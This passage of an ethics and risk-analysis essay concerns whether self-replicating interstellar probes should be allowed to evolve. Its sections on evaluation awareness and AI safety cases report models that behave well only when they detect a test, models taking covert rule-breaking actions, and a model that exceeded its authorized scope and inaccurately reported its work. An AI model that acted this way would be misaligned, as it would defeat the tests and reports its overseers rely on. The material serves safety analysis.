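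D means that the machines come to differ from their design, G means that some of them then have independent goals, H means that some of those goals would harm those the machines meet, R means that others live within reach, and S means that the makers cannot reliably stop the machines. The vertical bar means "given that".

The conditions are easy to get wrong. S concerns machines that already have goals their makers would reject, and such machines have a reason to avoid a shutdown. If the makers shut down 99% of the probes that developed ordinary faults in trials, that result doesn't justify putting S at 1%. If they could stop only half of the machines with goals they would reject, S would be 50% and the whole product would be fifty times larger.

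The chain also leaves out harm by machines without independent goals, such as the mining probe that lost its exception for living worlds. With invented values of 90%, 10%, 50%, 40% and 50%, the chain comes to 0.9%. In a second route to harm, the machines change but develop no independent goals. If a malfunction causes harm in 20% of such cases, other civilizations are within reach in 40%, and the makers fail to stop the machines in 30%, this route adds 1.9%, about twice as much as the first.

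| Link | Evidence that could exist now | What only an experiment could supply | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: change | Error rates of memory and codes; evolving software | How many altered copies of a real replicator can still reproduce | Rare faults that a whole branch shares |
| G: goals | Conduct of AI agents | Whether an isolated population drifts from its task | Goals that appear only after thousands of generations |
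| H: harm | The design; simulated encounters | Conduct towards mock settlements and unfamiliar materials | What an undiscovered civilization needs or fears |
| R: reach | Travel times; telescope surveys | Close inspection of nearby systems by flyby probes | Quiet civilizations, and those that arise after launch |
| S: control | Shutdown tests on existing systems | Attempts to recapture machines that resist | Control across light-years and millennia |

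The makers would have little beyond expert opinion for several of these links. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials either, and argues that imprecise and contested estimates are unavoidable when doing nothing is also a choice. That is right, but errors in a chain multiply. If each of the five estimates could be three times too high or too low, their product could be 243 times too high or too low. The makers should therefore use ranges and focus their research on the links where the ranges are widest.

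### What a test of one generation can establish

If a share p of all probes would misbehave, the chance that none misbehaves in a test of n probes is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly exp(−pn). This chance drops below 5% once pn exceeds 3, so after n clean tests the makers can be fairly confident that p is below 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, p is probably below three in 10,000, which still allows 30 million bad probes in a fleet of 10¹¹. To lower the limit to one bad probe, the makers would have to test three times as many probes as they plan to build.

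Testing assumes that the tested machines resemble the ones that arrive. Suppose one probe in a million never reports home and leaves 1.5 times as many copies per generation as a probe that does. A test of a thousand probes will almost certainly miss these silent probes. The result will be accurate for nearly all the probes that exist at the time, but silent probes will be in the majority after 35 generations.

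Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, an ethical analysis of robots that reproduce and evolve, trace the problem to what they call second-order engineering, in which people build a system that builds the robots. They conclude that an assessment has to cover the courses evolution might take as well as the current robots. They distinguish three risks:

- multiplication: the robots use up space, energy or materials by sheer numbers, as locusts do;
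- maladaptation: selection for a task favours harmful ways of doing it, such as cutting up car tyres for the rubber;
- domination: the robots become so much more capable than people that they end up arranging human life, perhaps benevolently.

A test of a single robot would probably miss the risks of both multiplication and domination. Multiplying robots, like locusts, would do damage through their numbers, and each step towards domination might look like good service.

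### Machines that recognise a test

A capable machine may also behave well only because it has worked out that it is being tested. AI researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a study of training meant to stop models from taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in its o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. When the researchers altered this awareness, models acted covertly less often if they were aware of a test than if they were not. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models getting better at spotting tests.

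Anthropic got a similar result by steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it runs. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from expressing awareness of a test made it misbehave more in some scenarios designed to tempt it.

The same paper reports that frontier models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test, but that they probably sometimes detected one without writing so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of this detection inside six models with public weights. In every model, a simple readout of internal activity could distinguish tests from ordinary use, with a best score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These internal representations did not reliably match what the models wrote or how they responded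 to steering. A readout can therefore show that a model contains the information, but not that the information affects its behavior.

Some tests are also easier to spot than others. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both how well a model recognises tests and how recognisable each test is. Makers could use the second measure to discard their least convincing tests.

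An interstellar probe would be much harder to fool than a chatbot, because it could compare the starlight with its charts or notice that its shielding showed no wear from a flight of several centuries. But a lineage of probes might not need to understand that it was being tested. Ofria's programs in Avida evolved to pass his test without understanding anything, and makers who tested every new probe and destroyed the failures would be repeating his experiment with more capable machines.

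### Trials that include descendants

A central factory like Eiben's "birth clinic" would suit a trial at home, though it would defeat the purpose of an interstellar fleet. Eiben and colleagues propose that such a centre test each new robot before release. Staff could also examine the instructions for a new robot and destroy them before anyone builds it. If the makers gave the robots values, such as a lack of interest in reproducing on their own, the centre would have to check that each new robot still had them.

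Simulating evolution is cheaper still. Eiben and colleagues think current methods cannot predict how a real robot population will evolve, and they suspect that part of the difficulty is fundamental. They note that weather and epidemic models are useful without being exact. But forecasters can correct their models against observed weather, and probe-makers would have no earlier launches to learn from. A simulation can reveal a danger the makers had not thought of, but it is much worse at showing that there is none, because simulated machines can exploit only the physics its programmers included.

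An isolated population of real machines, perhaps on a barren asteroid, would have no such limit. If a generation takes a year without travel, the 35 generations that the silent probes need would take 35 years, compared with over 3,500 in flight. But if one copy in 100,000 is altered, a population of 10,000 machines copying themselves for 100 generations would produce only about ten altered copies, compared with a million in a galactic fleet. The makers could raise the error rate a thousandfold and get 10,000 altered copies from the same trial, but high mutation rates favour programs that tolerate mutations, so the trial population would evolve differently from the fleet.

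Even long trials can miss rare changes. Since 1988, Richard Lenski's laboratory has grown twelve separate populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in flasks containing citrate, which the species normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. One population evolved the ability after more than 30,000 generations, but the other eleven did not. Anyone who had ended the experiment at generation 30,000 would have seen no such change in any of the twelve populations and wrongly concluded that it could not happen.

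The makers could also proceed in stages, for example from a sealed workshop to an asteroid and then to a lifeless nearby star. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a comparable approach to a model built for long tasks. Limited use by the company's own staff revealed failures that earlier tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Stages are useful as long as the makers can go back to the previous one, which is no longer possible with self-replicating probes once the first copy leaves for a place the makers cannot reach.

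A trial can also turn into a release. Eiben and colleagues think it very unlikely that robots would find a way to breed outside their centre. They see a more realistic risk that robots would stop sharing their data, and suggest fitting each one with a recorder like an aircraft's black box. They also worry that robots might evolve features people find lovable, making a keeper hesitate to use the kill switch. If the machines are moral patients, this hesitation may be justified, and the trial itself needs a moral defence.

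Makers would need to test their containment by attacking it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has its strongest models try to break out of its research systems. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, still found several new vulnerabilities in October 2026.

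### When the safety argument is wrong

Suppose that after all this the makers have an argument that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. With X for the disaster and A for the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

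If the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the danger is one in 100 when it is, then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

The corrected figure is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the original. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so reducing the original estimate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻²⁰ would make almost no difference.

A one in 1,000 chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get, and a paper can contain a serious error without anyone retracting it. The danger if the argument fails is much harder to estimate. The one in 100 used here for that danger is an assumption. Ord and colleagues use one in 1,000 in their own example, which gives an overall risk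 of about 10⁻⁶.

The main example is a safety study for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. The study put the chance of making a dangerous kind of matter below two in a billion per year, but its argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. It did have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth and Moon having survived natural bombardment by cosmic rays, but no observers are left on planets that such collisions destroy. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed and fixed the gap after the collider had been running for five years. They put the chance even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

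*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports an even smaller number from the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. That figure can't be taken as the actual risk, because the chance of an error in the calculation is much larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation:

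P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

T means that the underlying theory is adequate, M means that the model built from it is adequate, and C means that the calculations are correct. In the argument for error-correcting codes, the theory is well established and the arithmetic behind an error rate of 10⁻²⁶ is simple. The weak point is the model, which assumes that failures are independent. Adding a sixth copy would lower the calculated error rate but would not fix this weakness.

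A second, independent argument would help far more. Suppose the makers also give each lineage a fixed stock of a part it cannot make, and the argument that this safeguard works has its own one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The chance that both arguments are flawed is then one in a million, and the danger falls from 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻⁸. But if both arguments assume that no probe can redesign itself, a single probe that did so could defeat both safeguards, and the second argument would add much less.

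Small, frequent failures can also expose a bad model. If the makers' model predicts ten altered copies in their isolated population and they find 500, they should distrust its prediction about catastrophes, even if all 500 are harmless. Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team argue that the danger is real while another assesses it.

Ord and colleagues argue that this correction does not forbid everything, even though any argument could be wrong. For something like dropping a pencil, disaster is as likely to follow from not doing it, so the two possibilities cancel out. They do not cancel for a replicating probe, because it could do harm in a known way and a probe that stays at home has no comparable risk. The correction also applies to alarming arguments, so someone who calculates that a lineage is 99.999% certain to destroy its neighbours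 should lower the figure to allow for their own mistakes.

### Planetary protection as a precedent

Space agencies already assess the risk of releasing something that multiplies on other worlds, namely microbes. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to explore celestial bodies in ways that avoid their "harmful contamination", and to consult other states before activities that could interfere harmfully with theirs. It does not define harmful contamination. COSPAR, an international scientific committee on space research, supplies the detail by sorting missions into five categories:

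- Category I: targets of no direct interest for the origin of life, such as some asteroids;
- Category II: targets of interest where contamination has only a remote chance of spoiling later research, such as Venus;
- Category III: flybys and orbiters of worlds where contamination could spoil it, such as Mars and Europa;
- Category IV: landers on those worlds;
- Category V: missions that return to Earth.

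The numerical limits began with a 1965 analysis by Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman, which led to a standard formula much like the chain for probes. The formula multiplies the number of microbes aboard by the chances that one survives the journey, reaches the surface alive, gets loose and grows there. In the 1960s COSPAR accepted a one in 1,000 chance of contaminating Mars over the planned period of exploration, and divided this allowance among the expected missions. For Europa's ocean the limit is one in 10,000 per mission.

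Mars landers that do not look for life may carry up to 300,000 bacterial spores on their exposed surfaces, averaging at most 300 per square metre. The Viking landers of 1976 carried roughly this many before engineers baked them. Baking cut the number by a factor of about 10,000, to 30. After Viking found the surface hostile to life, COSPAR dropped the baking requirement for missions that do not look for life. For 300,000 spores to stay within a one in 10,000 limit on the chance of contamination, each spore's chance of surviving, getting loose and multiplying would have to be below about three in ten billion.

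The method transfers well in requiring mission planners to set a risk limit before launch and show that they meet it. But a limit for each mission does not keep the total risk low when there are many missions. If each of 10¹¹ probes had a one in 10,000 chance of doing serious harm, about ten million of them would be expected to do so. To keep the risk from the whole fleet at one in 1,000, each probe would need a limit of 10⁻¹⁴, and the makers can calculate that figure only if they know how many probes there will eventually be. Another problem is that technicians can swab a spacecraft and count its spores before launch, but they cannot test for a mutation that will happen 3,000 years later.

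A committee of the US National Research Council recommended in 2012 that agencies stop multiplying probabilities to estimate the risk of contaminating icy moons, because several factors were too poorly known. It proposed a series of yes-or-no questions instead, such as whether the target has liquid water. Probe-makers could likewise ask whether the machine can reproduce without a part from home. If they are sure it cannot, they can skip the hardest estimates.

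Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty sets out duties that states owe one another, and much of planetary protection exists to keep other worlds fit for research. The inhabitants of another system are not parties to the treaty, so it does not require anyone to consult them.

### Thresholds and safety cases in AI

AI companies have to decide whether to release machines whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. Many have adopted policies that set conditions for halting development or deployment when safeguards are inadequate, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability could create new ways of causing severe harm, and needs safeguards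 during development too.

Early evidence that a model called Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity contributed to a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). But thresholds only cover dangers that somebody knows how to measure. The 2025 framework lists autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability that matters most in a probe, as a subject for research, outside the categories with mature tests. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

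A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). It puts the burden of proof on the builder. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use such arguments to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for writing safety cases, but only for the reinforcement learning stage of training. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI also tells developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set levels of recognition that block further progress.

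In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the list of measures but doubts that completing every measure would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. A list of known dangers doesn't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

A plan for checking OpenAI's safety cases suggests what a probe-maker would have to show. Thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Thezvi complains that the outside assessors will have less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised. All four claims concern existing models, whereas the makers of an evolving lineage would have to defend them for machines that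 nobody has built yet.

OpenAI also withheld a finished model, confirming on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model sometimes exceeded its authorized scope by continuing without asking permission or by using outside tools when that was unsafe. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it did not always accurately report what it had done. The model had become less "lazy" about difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions. Makers of interstellar probes would face the same choice, since a probe that gives up easily is of little use.

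GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on tests of alignment (how well a model acts as people intend) than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than a month earlier. This is a small example of why good results for one generation do not guarantee good results for the next. The parallel with evolving machines is imperfect, because OpenAI's engineers produced the change through further training and the model did not copy itself.

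Probe-makers could adopt the basic procedure by setting the standard before they see the results, giving somebody the authority to refuse a launch, and writing down the argument so that critics can attack it. But they would get no second attempt once a probe's descendants had scattered, whereas OpenAI could try again because it kept GPT-6.1 Astra on computers it controlled and hoped to use the same base model for later versions.

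OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since its chief executive said that users would not have liked it, but the makers of a probe might be satisfied with one that endangers only strangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The makers of an interstellar fleet would have to rewrite that definition to include civilizations that do not use dollars and whose members may not be people in any familiar sense.

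## How the risk weighs against autonomy

Suppose the makers estimate a 1% chance that their lineage would destroy another civilization. They still have to decide what to do. The machines have done nothing yet, and most of them would never harm anyone. The civilization at risk can't say whether it would accept that chance in return for whatever the probes might bring, because nobody knows where it is or whether it exists. The makers have to judge between the machines and that civilization, but they have their own reasons for wanting the launch.

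### Restraining people who have done nothing wrong

Societies already restrain some people for what they carry or might do. Mary Mallon, a cook in New York, carried typhoid without feeling ill and infected people she cooked for. The city confined her in 1907 and released her in 1910 after she promised to stop cooking. She went back to it, and the city confined her again from 1915 until she died in 1938. She had not chosen to be a carrier, and the case for quarantine did not depend on blaming her for it. Critics usually complain that the city confined her for too long and left other healthy carriers free.

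A state that keeps a man in prison after his sentence ends, because it expects him to offend again, has a weaker justification. Suppose ten prisoners in a thousand would kill someone if released, and a test identifies nine of them but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. The state would detain 108 people, 99 of whom would never have killed anyone. A better test would reduce that number, but it would not answer the objection that a prisoner can decide not to kill, whereas Mallon could not decide to stop being infectious.

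Philosophers have also argued about innocent threats, people who will kill someone through no fault of their own. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1991 example, a villain pushes a man off a cliff, and the man will crush you unless you tilt your awning, which would kill him. Thomson thought you may tilt it, because he would otherwise violate your right not to be killed. Jeff McMahan replies that a falling man violates rights no more than a falling boulder does, and that people lose their protection against being killed only if they are responsible for the threat. He contrasts the falling man with a careful driver whose well-kept car suddenly veers towards a pedestrian. The driver is responsible to some degree, because he chose to drive knowing that cars occasionally do this.

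A probe with a harmful copying error is in the falling man's position. On Thomson's view, the inhabitants of a system in its path may destroy the probe, but on McMahan's they would need a different justification, such as that losing one machine is a far lesser evil than losing a civilization. The makers are more like the driver, since they chose to launch knowing that copies sometimes go wrong. If somebody has to bear the burden of preventing the harm, McMahan's reasoning suggests that it should fall on the makers first.

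Restricting a lineage can resemble either quarantine or detention. A machine cannot choose which errors turn up in its copies, so limiting its copying is much like the city's quarantine of Mallon. But if the machine can reason about its conduct, forbidding it to travel because it might decide to attack somebody is like the prisoner's detention. Limits on copying are therefore easier to justify than limits on what an intelligent machine does with its own life.

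### Conditions for restraint

Restraint of this kind is defensible only if the danger is probable and severe enough, the restraint is necessary, nothing milder would work, someone reviews it, and those restrained get something in return. Severity is the easiest condition to meet here, since the harm would be the loss of a civilization.

A lineage of machines can meet the condition on probability even when no single machine in it does. If a fleet of 10¹¹ probes is likely to contain one dangerous machine, any particular probe has about a one in a hundred billion chance of being it. Nobody would lock a person up on those odds. But airports screen every passenger during an epidemic because they can't tell who is infected, and passengers accept it because screening takes only a few minutes. Likewise, makers who restrict every probe to guard against one need a restriction that burdens each probe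 very little.

Restriction isn't necessary if nobody is within the machines' range, or if the machines stay where their makers can still stop them. It becomes necessary just before launch, the last point at which anyone can act.

To find the mildest restriction that would work, the makers can check which of a machine's four claims each option overrides. Requiring every copy to be exact would override only the claim to have descendants unlike itself, provided that machines cannot pass on changes they make to themselves. If exact copying is achievable, disabling all copying would restrict machines more than the danger requires.

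Review is the hardest safeguard to provide for an interstellar lineage. Mallon could at least petition a court for her release, but a restriction built into the first probe will still be operating 5,000 years later, when the danger may have passed and the machines may have become something nobody foresaw. The makers could include a receiver so that they could lift the restriction remotely, but a forged signal could then lift it too. A restriction that expired on a fixed date would only postpone the danger. Any restriction built into a departing fleet therefore has to be defensible even if nobody ever reviews it.

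The city could have compensated Mallon with a pension for staying out of kitchens. Machines that have to give up varied offspring could similarly get energy, spare parts, a long working life and freedom to revise their own projects. A destroyed civilization can't be compensated, which is one reason to put its safety ahead of a machine's lesser losses.

### Expected value

These conditions cover what to consider but not how much risk is too much. The standard rule in risk analysis is to multiply each outcome's value by its probability, add up the results for each action, and choose the action with the highest total. Under this rule, a 1% chance of killing ten billion people counts as a loss of 100 million lives, and the makers should launch only if they expect benefits worth more than that.

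The rule works well when the same kind of decision comes up many times. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) gives the example of a region that expects 300 traffic deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, chance largely evens out, so compulsory belts will save about 100 people a year. But chance cannot even out when there is only one launch, which either destroys a civilization or does not.

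Weighing risks by expected value also rules out some reasonable kinds of caution. Someone who especially wants to avoid disasters might prefer a one in 1,000 chance that one person dies to a one in 100,000 chance that fifty do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), expected value does not allow that preference if all deaths are valued equally, because the expected toll is 0.001 deaths in the first case and 0.0005 in the second.

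The rule also leaves out who bears the risk. Hansson imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas and expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a one in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected toll is 0.9 deaths if the repairman goes in and ten if he does not, but Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put nearly all the danger on one person. Machines could make the same complaint if their makers placed a heavy and certain burden on them to spare strangers a remote risk. The complaint would be much weaker if they lost only the chance to have unusual offspring.

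The risk is hardest to weigh when the probability is tiny and the possible harm is vast. Someone could argue that there is a one in 10¹⁵ chance that the lineage will prevent 10³⁰ future lives in the galaxy. The expected loss is 10¹⁵ lives, far more than any benefit to the makers. But an admirer of the machines can reply that there is the same chance that their descendants will include 10³⁰ wonderful minds, which makes restraint look equally disastrous. Nobody can check the numbers in either argument, and the result favors whichever side assumes the larger number.

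The makers could ignore any probability of harm below some limit. As with the contamination limits for spacecraft, they would have to apply that limit to the whole lineage, not to each probe separately.

### Precaution

When probability estimates are this poor, an obvious alternative is the precautionary principle, which in its strong form forbids any action that might cause grave and irreversible harm. Critics such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein object that this forbids precautions as well, since they can also cause harm. The principle therefore rules out every option if all of them could end in disaster. Here, the makers might die out at home because they never sent machines to settle elsewhere. A restricted probe might lack the flexibility to rescue a civilization from an asteroid. Restriction might also wrong billions of machines.

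The legal version of the principle is more modest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that treaties since 1992 have applied it where scientists have reason to suspect a danger but can't yet prove it. Under it, people may, and often should, take measures in such cases. An airline that suspects an engine fault delays the flight, because a needless delay is a much smaller mistake than a crash. Sunstein's objection doesn't apply to this version, because it doesn't require anyone to prevent every conceivable harm. It is also a reply to makers who say that nobody has proved that replicating machines evolve dangerously. But it doesn't specify which measures to take or how much to give up for them.

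In *Preparing for the next pandemic*, the philosopher Birch (2024) proposes testing whether a precaution is proportionate to a threat by asking whether it is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent. In a post for Oxford University Press (2024), he argues that "err on the side of caution" is useless advice by itself because it fits ruinously expensive measures and trivial gestures equally well. He also denies that proportionality is a cost-benefit calculation, since people disagree too deeply about values to measure everything on a single scale.

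Suppose the makers consider a rule that every probe must copy itself exactly. Copying accurately is not wrong in itself, so the rule is permissible in principle. It is adequate only if it reduces the risk to an acceptable level, which it may not do if the probes are clever enough to redesign themselves. It is reasonably necessary if no less burdensome measure would work as well. Consistency is harder to show, because it again raises the question of why settlers deserve more trust than probes.

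Birch's framework also covers the machines themselves. *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* argues that it is negligent not to consider precautions on behalf of a system that is a serious candidate for sentience. The makers therefore have to be cautious both about harming their machines and about what the machines might harm, and the two can conflict. Zuradzki objects that Birch does not clearly separate different kinds of risk aversion, which can lead to different policies. The objection is strong here because makers who most want to avoid the worst outcome would stop the machines from evolving, while makers who most want to avoid doing wrong themselves might hesitate to restrict machines that are already conscious and innocent.

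Birch wants citizens' assemblies to judge proportionality. An assembly of makers could work through the four tests, but the inhabitants of other systems and machines not yet built could not attend. The makers could at least appoint people to argue for the interests of both groups.

### Exposing others to risk

Hansson starts from the person exposed. He thinks everyone has a right, which other considerations can sometimes override, not to have others put them at risk. The question is when someone may override it. He builds up his answer by amending a series of rules that fail:

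1. Nobody may face a risk unless a greater benefit outweighs it. This lets a factory poison its neighbours if its distant customers gain enough.
2. The benefit must go to the person exposed. This would stop all driving, because a stranger's car journey is no use to me.
3. People may also share the same risk if each gains from the arrangement. This allows driving, but not more complicated exchanges, as when I live near a factory whose goods you use and you live near one whose goods I use.
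4. The risk must belong to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. This permits a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only barely better off than it would be alone.
5. The system must also be equitable.

A replicating fleet clearly fails the fifth rule if the inhabitants of other systems get nothing from it. The freedom to launch their own probes, like everyone's freedom to drive, may not be enough of a benefit. A society without telescopes can't launch anything, and even an advanced one may not want the freedom to endanger others enough to accept the same danger in return. To satisfy the rule, the makers would need to offer the inhabitants something worth more to them than the risk, such as probes that deflect asteroids from inhabited planets.

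Actual consent cannot settle the matter, both because of the distances and because, as Hansson points out, nobody could drive a car or heat a house if everyone had a veto over every risk. Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to if they did not know who they were going to be. In this case, they might be makers, machines or inhabitants of a planet in the fleet's path.

John Rawls thought that people who didn't know whose place they would occupy would choose the arrangement whose worst place is least bad. The worst-placed are probably those the machines kill, so Rawls's choosers would restrict the machines. John Harsanyi thought people would assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise expected value. Suppose restriction deprives each of 100 billion machines of 1% of the value of a life, a total loss equal to a billion lives, while free evolution brings a 1% chance of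 ten billion deaths, or 100 million expected deaths. Harsanyi's choosers would then let the machines evolve. They would choose restriction instead if the makers built it into the first machine and its descendants didn't mind it, because the loss to the machines would be almost nothing. So even under Harsanyi's rule, which is the most favourable to free evolution, the number of machines is a reason to allow it only if restriction makes them worse off.

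### When it is worth waiting

The makers can run a trial before deciding whether to launch or give up. Let p be the chance that the lineage is dangerous, q the chance that a trial reveals the danger if it exists, H the harm a dangerous lineage would do, and c the loss caused by the delay. The machines bear part of this loss, since those in the trial are confined and the rest have to wait.

If the makers launch now, the expected harm is pH. If they wait and stop any lineage that the trial shows to be dangerous, they pay c and still suffer the harm when the trial misses the danger, which adds p(1 − q)H. Waiting is better when

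c + p(1 − q)H < pH, or pqH > c

Take H as ten billion lives and express the cost of delay in lives as well:

| p | q | c | pqH | Is the trial worth the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 100,000 | 50 million | Yes |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | No |
| 1 in a million | 50% | 100,000 | 5,000 | No |
| 1 in a million | 50% | 1,000 | 5,000 | Yes |

A trial could plausibly have a q of one in 100,000. If one alteration in a million is dangerous and a trial produces ten altered copies, the chance that it includes the dangerous one is about one in 100,000. That trial is not worth the delay, but that doesn't mean the makers should launch, because the inequality only compares launching now with launching after a clean trial. If pH, the expected harm, is greater than everything the launch would achieve, the makers should do neither. Passing that trial would leave p at about 1%, whereas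 passing one with a q of 50% would lower it to about 0.5%.

The formula leaves out false alarms, and also the good that a dangerous lineage might have done before it went wrong. Both can matter. Let V be the value of the lineage and f the chance that the trial condemns a harmless one. Then waiting is better when

pq(H − V) > c + (1 − p)fV

If p is 1%, q is 50% and the lineage is worth a billion lives, a 5% false-alarm rate raises the right-hand side to about 49.6 million and lowers the left to 45 million, so waiting becomes the worse choice. But this assumes that a false alarm ends the project for good. If the makers can investigate and repeat the trial, they lose some more time rather than all of V.

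This is why it matters so much that makers who wait too long can usually still launch, but cannot call back a lineage launched too soon once it has spread over hundreds of light-years. They also need not wait forever. If every trial found half of the remaining dangers, the gains in the example would be roughly 50 million lives, then 25 million, and so on, and the tenth trial would gain fewer lives than the 100,000 it loses.

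However, restraint can become permanent by accident. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) compares two six-month pauses in building superintelligent AI. In one, a developer with a year's lead stops to check its safety mechanisms, knowing that rivals will catch up if it waits too long. In the other, governments impose a worldwide moratorium, during which public opposition may harden and the agencies that enforce it may grow. He thinks the moratorium is more likely to result in superintelligent AI never being built. Makers who want only a temporary delay should therefore say beforehand what result would end it. They should also consider that a civilization that waits 10,000 years may die out first.

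### Four policies

One option is to **never build** self-replicating machines. Engineers call removing a hazard "inherent safety", as when a factory switches to a solvent that cannot burn instead of installing sprinklers. The best form of this policy still allows exploration. One of Michaud's readers imagined a civilization building trillions of long-lived probes that could not copy themselves. The policy wrongs no machine. The main objection is that it binds only those who accept it, so it may leave the galaxy to less scrupulous makers. The prudent civilizations that Sagan and Newman imagined may be too far away to stop them. The policy also gives up whatever good replicating machines would have done.

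**One option is to build machines that cannot evolve.** The best version combines error-correcting codes, designs in which any surviving error is fatal, and a fixed stock of some essential part. These are all built into the first machine, so no machine loses an ability it once had. The makers would also tell the probes to keep away from inhabited systems, since perfect copying would not help if the original design had no rule about inhabited moons. The *Titanic* taught engineers that stronger early barriers do little good if people neglect the later ones, in that case the lifeboats. The main objection is that a probe able to look after itself for centuries may be able to get round all these measures.

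**Permit evolution in stages.** The makers let a population evolve at home, watch it, and extend its range as evidence accumulates. Of the three policies that build replicators, only this one lets existing machines have varied descendants while somebody can still intervene. Car makers learned about airbags in a similar way. They tested them on dummies of many sizes before introducing them widely around 1990, and when people still got hurt, engineers studied the accidents and made the airbags safer. But those injuries were mostly minor, and the reports came back quickly. The last stage of this policy, however, is an irreversible release, and the machines that leave will keep evolving after the final test.

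The makers could release the machines freely. The strongest case for this combines the machines' own claim to direct themselves with the succession view, which holds that evolved machines may live far better lives than their makers. It is most persuasive if the makers have good evidence that nobody else lives within the machines' reach. But new civilizations may arise after launch, and free release exposes them to a danger from which they may gain nothing.

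The third policy is best for machines that stay at home. For machines that leave, the second is better than the third, because the freedom to have varied descendants is the weakest of the machines' claims and the one that creates the danger. If the makers cannot build a replicator that reliably keeps to its design, they should send probes that cannot copy themselves. Free release would be reasonable only if the makers had far better evidence than anyone has that the galaxy is empty, or if they could trust the machines' goals to survive any amount of change.

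### Who may decide

Even makers with excellent motives would launch too often if each group could decide alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why. Suppose N groups could each launch, and each wants to do so only if it would be good overall. The true value of launching is V*, and each group's estimate is off by a random error. If V* is negative and a single group has a chance a of wrongly thinking it positive, the chance that at least one group launches is

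1 − (1 − a)^N

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and V* is −1, then a, the chance that a group acting alone would launch, is about 16%. With four groups, the chance that at least one launches is about 50%, and with twenty it is 97%. The most optimistic group, which is the most likely to have made a mistake, decides for everybody.

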